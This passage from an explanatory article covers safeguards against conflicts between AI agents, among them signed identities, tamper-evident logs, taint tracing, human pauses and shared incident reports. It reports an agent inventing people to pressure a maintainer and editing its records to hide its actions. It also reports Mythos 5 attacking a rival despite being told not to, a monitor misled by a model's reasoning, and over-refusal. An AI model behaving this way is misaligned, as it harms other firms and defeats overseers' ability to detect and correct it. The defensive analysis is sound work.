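Signed messages can reduce misidentification. An agent signs each message with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and whether anyone has altered it. If the warehouse service accepted only signed cancellations, an outsider without B's key couldn't cancel A's bookings in B's name. A's agent could also detect a fake entry in the log by checking the signatures itself.

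The signature has to be traceable to somebody who is accountable for the agent. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each running copy of an agent its own lasting identifier, linked to a named owner. The UK incident shows why an account name isn't enough. One agent invented several people to pressure the maintainer, and later agents used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

A deceived agent can send a false message with a valid signature. After reading the forged log, A's agent could sign a complaint that B had attacked it, and the signature would pass every check. Signatures help just as little if an outsider steals B's key or plants an order that B's agent obeys.

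A single party can also register many agents and have them vouch for each other, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Reid and colleagues report that on Moltbook, a social network for agents, researchers could trace more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 human owners. Linking identities to verified owners would let others count a thousand agents with the same owner as one source.

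Payment companies already use a form of agent identity. In January 2026, Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets the shop and the banks recognise when an agent, rather than the cardholder, is making a purchase. But no widely trusted organisation issues identities to agents on the open internet. The technical standards are mature, according to Reid and colleagues, but nobody has the funding and authority to do for agents what the free service Let's Encrypt did for secure websites. Stolen identities are also hard to withdraw, because the issuer may have no way to tell everyone who might still accept them.

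### Knowing what happened

A tamper-evident log makes later changes visible. In a common design, each entry includes a short value computed from the previous entry, so altering or deleting an old entry leaves a mismatch. This reduces false alarms from records inserted afterwards. It also makes real attacks less likely to be missed, since an attacker can't erase the evidence unnoticed. In the UK incident, an agent edited its earlier public activity to look harmless after somebody challenged its code.

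Each firm normally keeps its own log, and an investigator may be unable to combine them. Reid and colleagues propose that every participant sign the record of its own agents' actions and that a shared identity system connect the records. As they point out, a signature proves only that the participant committed to the record's accuracy, not that the action happened. If an outsider introduces a false entry when the service first writes the record, the log will preserve that entry unchanged. B also can't prove that it cancelled nothing unless A has reason to think B's log is complete.

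Such logs can also harm a firm commercially, because a booking history may reveal its customers and plans. Cryptographic methods can let an agent prove a narrow claim, such as that it has enough money for a purchase, without revealing its balance. They would be harder to apply to a claim that something never happened.

Provenance records can help detect synthetic evidence. A camera or editing program can attach a signed history to an image, showing what device or software produced it and what changes followed. A viewer can then notice when the history is missing or doesn't match the image. But many genuine images have no such record, so a defender who rejected everything without one would miss some real attacks. A valid record also doesn't rule out a staged event filmed with a real camera.

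For other kinds of data, Reid and colleagues suggest taint tracing, which gives each item a label of origin that stays attached as agents pass the item on. This would help with the smears and false confirmations that have spread among agents in experiments. If 42 agents repeat a story and every copy has the same origin, A's agent can treat it as one report.

Taint tracing may conflict with another defence that Reid and colleagues recommend, a layer between agents that paraphrases their messages to disrupt hidden instructions. Paraphrasing a signed message invalidates its signature, so the system would have to keep the original message and its label for investigators.

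### Checking with somebody else

Cross-checks reduce false alarms and misidentification if the sources are independent. A's agent could compare the log with its own booking confirmations, then ask the warehouse whether the trucks still had their slots. Trading firms whose programs checked other sources were not misled by the 2013 White House hoax. But a real attacker can continue while the check runs, and B's denial might fail the check even if it is true, because no second source can confirm it.

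The operator of a shared service may be the best source of evidence. It can see whether either agent sent any cancellations and whether both sides are reporting attacks that never went through its system. Reid and colleagues recommend such monitoring across all participants, which would also help with detection failures. But everyone then depends on the operator, and in the warehouse the outsider corrupted the operator's own log. On the open internet, there may be no operator.

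A direct channel between the owners would give the accused side a chance to explain before the other side acts. The owners would exchange contact details in advance and use a route the agents don't control. B's owner could then check B's records and confirm that B had cancelled nothing. If the owners hadn't exchanged details beforehand, an outsider could impersonate one of them, as researchers did in the impostor experiments.

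The channel can correct a false alarm or a misidentification only if A has some reason to believe B's denial. Even an honest owner might not know that someone had hijacked its agent. Reid and colleagues suggest agreeing beforehand on who will settle disputes, so that owners don't get stuck when each insists its agent behaved correctly. An agreed vocabulary would prevent some disputes. If one firm's system uses "released" for a slot that is now free and another uses it for a confirmed booking, an agent could mistake a routine message for sabotage.

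### Acting before the facts are in

The safest first response protects the agent's own position without hurting the suspect. A's agent could freeze its remaining bookings, save the log and book free slots to replace the ones it seems to have lost. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* describes supervising software that can do more than allow or block an action. It can also pause the agent, refer the decision to a person, reduce the agent's permissions, change the details of the action, postpone it or undo it.

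Some of these responses become impossible once another firm has relied on the action, for example if a supplier has already shipped the goods or hired a subcontractor. Reid and colleagues propose a cooling-off period before important transactions become final, but this would also slow honest transactions. A real attacker who expects only reversible measures also risks less by attacking.

A rule against automatic retaliation on ambiguous evidence would have stopped A's agent from taking B's slots. Game theory offers some support for the rule, since a defender can do best by promising not to punish after a weak signal of an attack. The drawback is that attackers will try to keep their signals weak. Owners can limit this problem by blocking attacks automatically and applying the rule only to responses that would harm others.

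The rule needs to be enforced outside the agent, because Mythos 5 attacked in three of 25 runs despite a section telling it not to. That rate may overstate how often a model would ignore a proper instruction, since the section was in a summary of past work, where an owner wouldn't normally put such an order. Still, an agent that lacks permission to cancel another firm's bookings can't cancel them, whatever it reads or concludes.

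For more harmful actions, the agent could pause until a person confirms. A simple calculation shows how long a pause is worth. Let p be the probability that the attack is real and c the loss per hour that an immediate response would have prevented. Let H be the harm of responding to an attack that the suspect didn't make, and r the chance that the person catches such a mistake. Pausing for t hours is worthwhile if pct is smaller than (1 − p)rH, so the longest worthwhile pause is

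(1 − p)rH / (pc).

Suppose A's agent is 80% sure, would lose two slots an hour to a real attack, and would do harm worth ten slots by retaliating wrongly. If the person catches half of all mistakes, the pause is worth up to about 38 minutes. At 50% confidence it is worth two and a half hours. If freezing its own bookings halves the agent's losses, both limits double. (These numbers are illustrative, and the formula treats the person's accuracy as fixed, although more time would probably improve it.)

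Human reviewers may be inaccurate. Reid and colleagues describe how people who face a constant stream of requests begin to trust the machine too much, tire, and approve requests by reflex. They recommend limiting each reviewer's workload and slowing or pausing some agents when requests exceed the limit. They also suggest inserting known errors to test whether reviewers notice. Both measures take staff time, and an attacker could exploit the limit by causing enough false alarms to slow the defenders down just before a real attack.

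An attacker can also keep each action below the level of harm that triggers a review. One stolen slot might not reach that level, but fifty over a week could be ruinous. The trigger should therefore depend on total losses as well as the size of each action. Trading halts use similar limits, and Reid and colleagues suggest keeping the exact triggers secret so that agents can't exploit them.

In the UK incident, a human maintainer refused the malicious code despite pressure from the invented people. UK AISI nevertheless judged that several cases were close calls whose outcome depended on human vigilance.

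Firms can share incident reports, although this defense is slow and can't stop the first attack. If one firm reports a forged log, others can check their own logs before blaming a rival, and a pattern across several pairs of firms may reveal a provocateur that no single pair could detect. But the reports may also embarrass the firms that file them, show forgers which tricks investigators have discovered, or spread a false accusation if nobody checks them.

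At present the problem is mostly a shortage of reports. Reid and colleagues find that existing databases record failures only once they become public, so they seldom include the subtler ones that companies discover internally. The UK institute published an account of its own failure within about a week, told GitHub (which hosted the software project) and contacted the other people affected. It had an unusually strong reason to be open, since its job is to find such behaviour.

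### Government and industry guidance

Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources commissioned the report by Reid and colleagues from Gradient Institute, a research organisation, and released it on 10 August 2026. The report's main contribution is sorting the safeguards by who can put them in place. It makes no policy recommendations and doesn't commit the government to anything.

| Who governs the agents | What that allows |
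|---|---|
| One organisation runs them all | It can set permissions, keep complete logs and shut agents down by itself |
| Several organisations share a service and its rules | They can agree on identities, joint logs, dispute procedures and monitoring |
| Agents meet on the open internet | Each owner can restrict its own agent, but everything shared depends on voluntary standards |

The warehouse case belongs in the middle row, where most of the useful safeguards need both firms and the service to cooperate. The same fight would be harder to stop on the open internet because no single operator can halt a failure that spreads across several platforms. Reid and colleagues say it is also unclear what legal protection someone would have if they ordered such a halt.

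Their advice for the open internet is to assume that any other agent may be hostile. They note that agents there can no longer tell a failure to coordinate from a deliberate attack. The advice makes sense for deciding which messages to trust, but it could make provocation easier if an agent also treats every setback as an attack. Experiments have found that some warnings about malicious messages make agents refuse harmless requests. An agent can require proof from all other agents without retaliating when something goes wrong.

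Other official guidance is more about how an organisation should manage its own agents. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026, which Reid and colleagues cite for taint tracing and for managing agents' permissions through the same systems that cover employees. The Australian government's cybersecurity website also had guidance on adopting AI agents by June. In industry, the security organisation OWASP issued a list of the ten main risks for 2026. The AIUC-1 standard covers tamper-evident logs within a single organisation, but A and B would need a log that works between organisations.

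After its incident, UK AISI announced tighter controls on internet access during cyber tests and live monitoring that can block an agent's actions. The incident went unnoticed for three days. Live monitoring would have shortened that delay, but a monitor that relies on an agent's own explanation can fail. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that one of its monitors would probably have missed an earlier incident because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

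### Tested and untested measures

| Measure | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agent identity | In commercial use for card payments |
| Tamper-evident logs | Worked in tests of the *Five-Plane* design's core software, without live agents |
| Replay | One detailed UK investigation, of an attack with no provocateur |
| Cross-checks | Anthropic's newest model did well with one liar among four informants |
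| A written order not to attack | Mythos 5 ignored it in three of 25 replays |
| Human confirmation | A maintainer stopped the malicious code in the UK incident |
| Media provenance, a channel between owners, shared incident reports | Apparently untested in conflicts between agents |

The results for logs are strong but limited. In tests of the *Five-Plane* design, the software detected tampering as intended, could reconstruct the evidence in every trial, and judged each action in a few millionths of a second, which is fast enough to keep up with agents. The tests don't show whether such software would recognise a forged grievance, and *Five-Plane* leaves a full trial with working agents for later.

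Reid and colleagues want organisations that share a service to test their agents together, in an environment close to the real one, over many rounds. A firm testing alone can use imitations of its rivals' agents, but it has to guess how the rivals built the real ones. Joint tests could show whether a pause or a call between owners ends a conflict. They would also require competing firms to let each other see their agents' mistakes.
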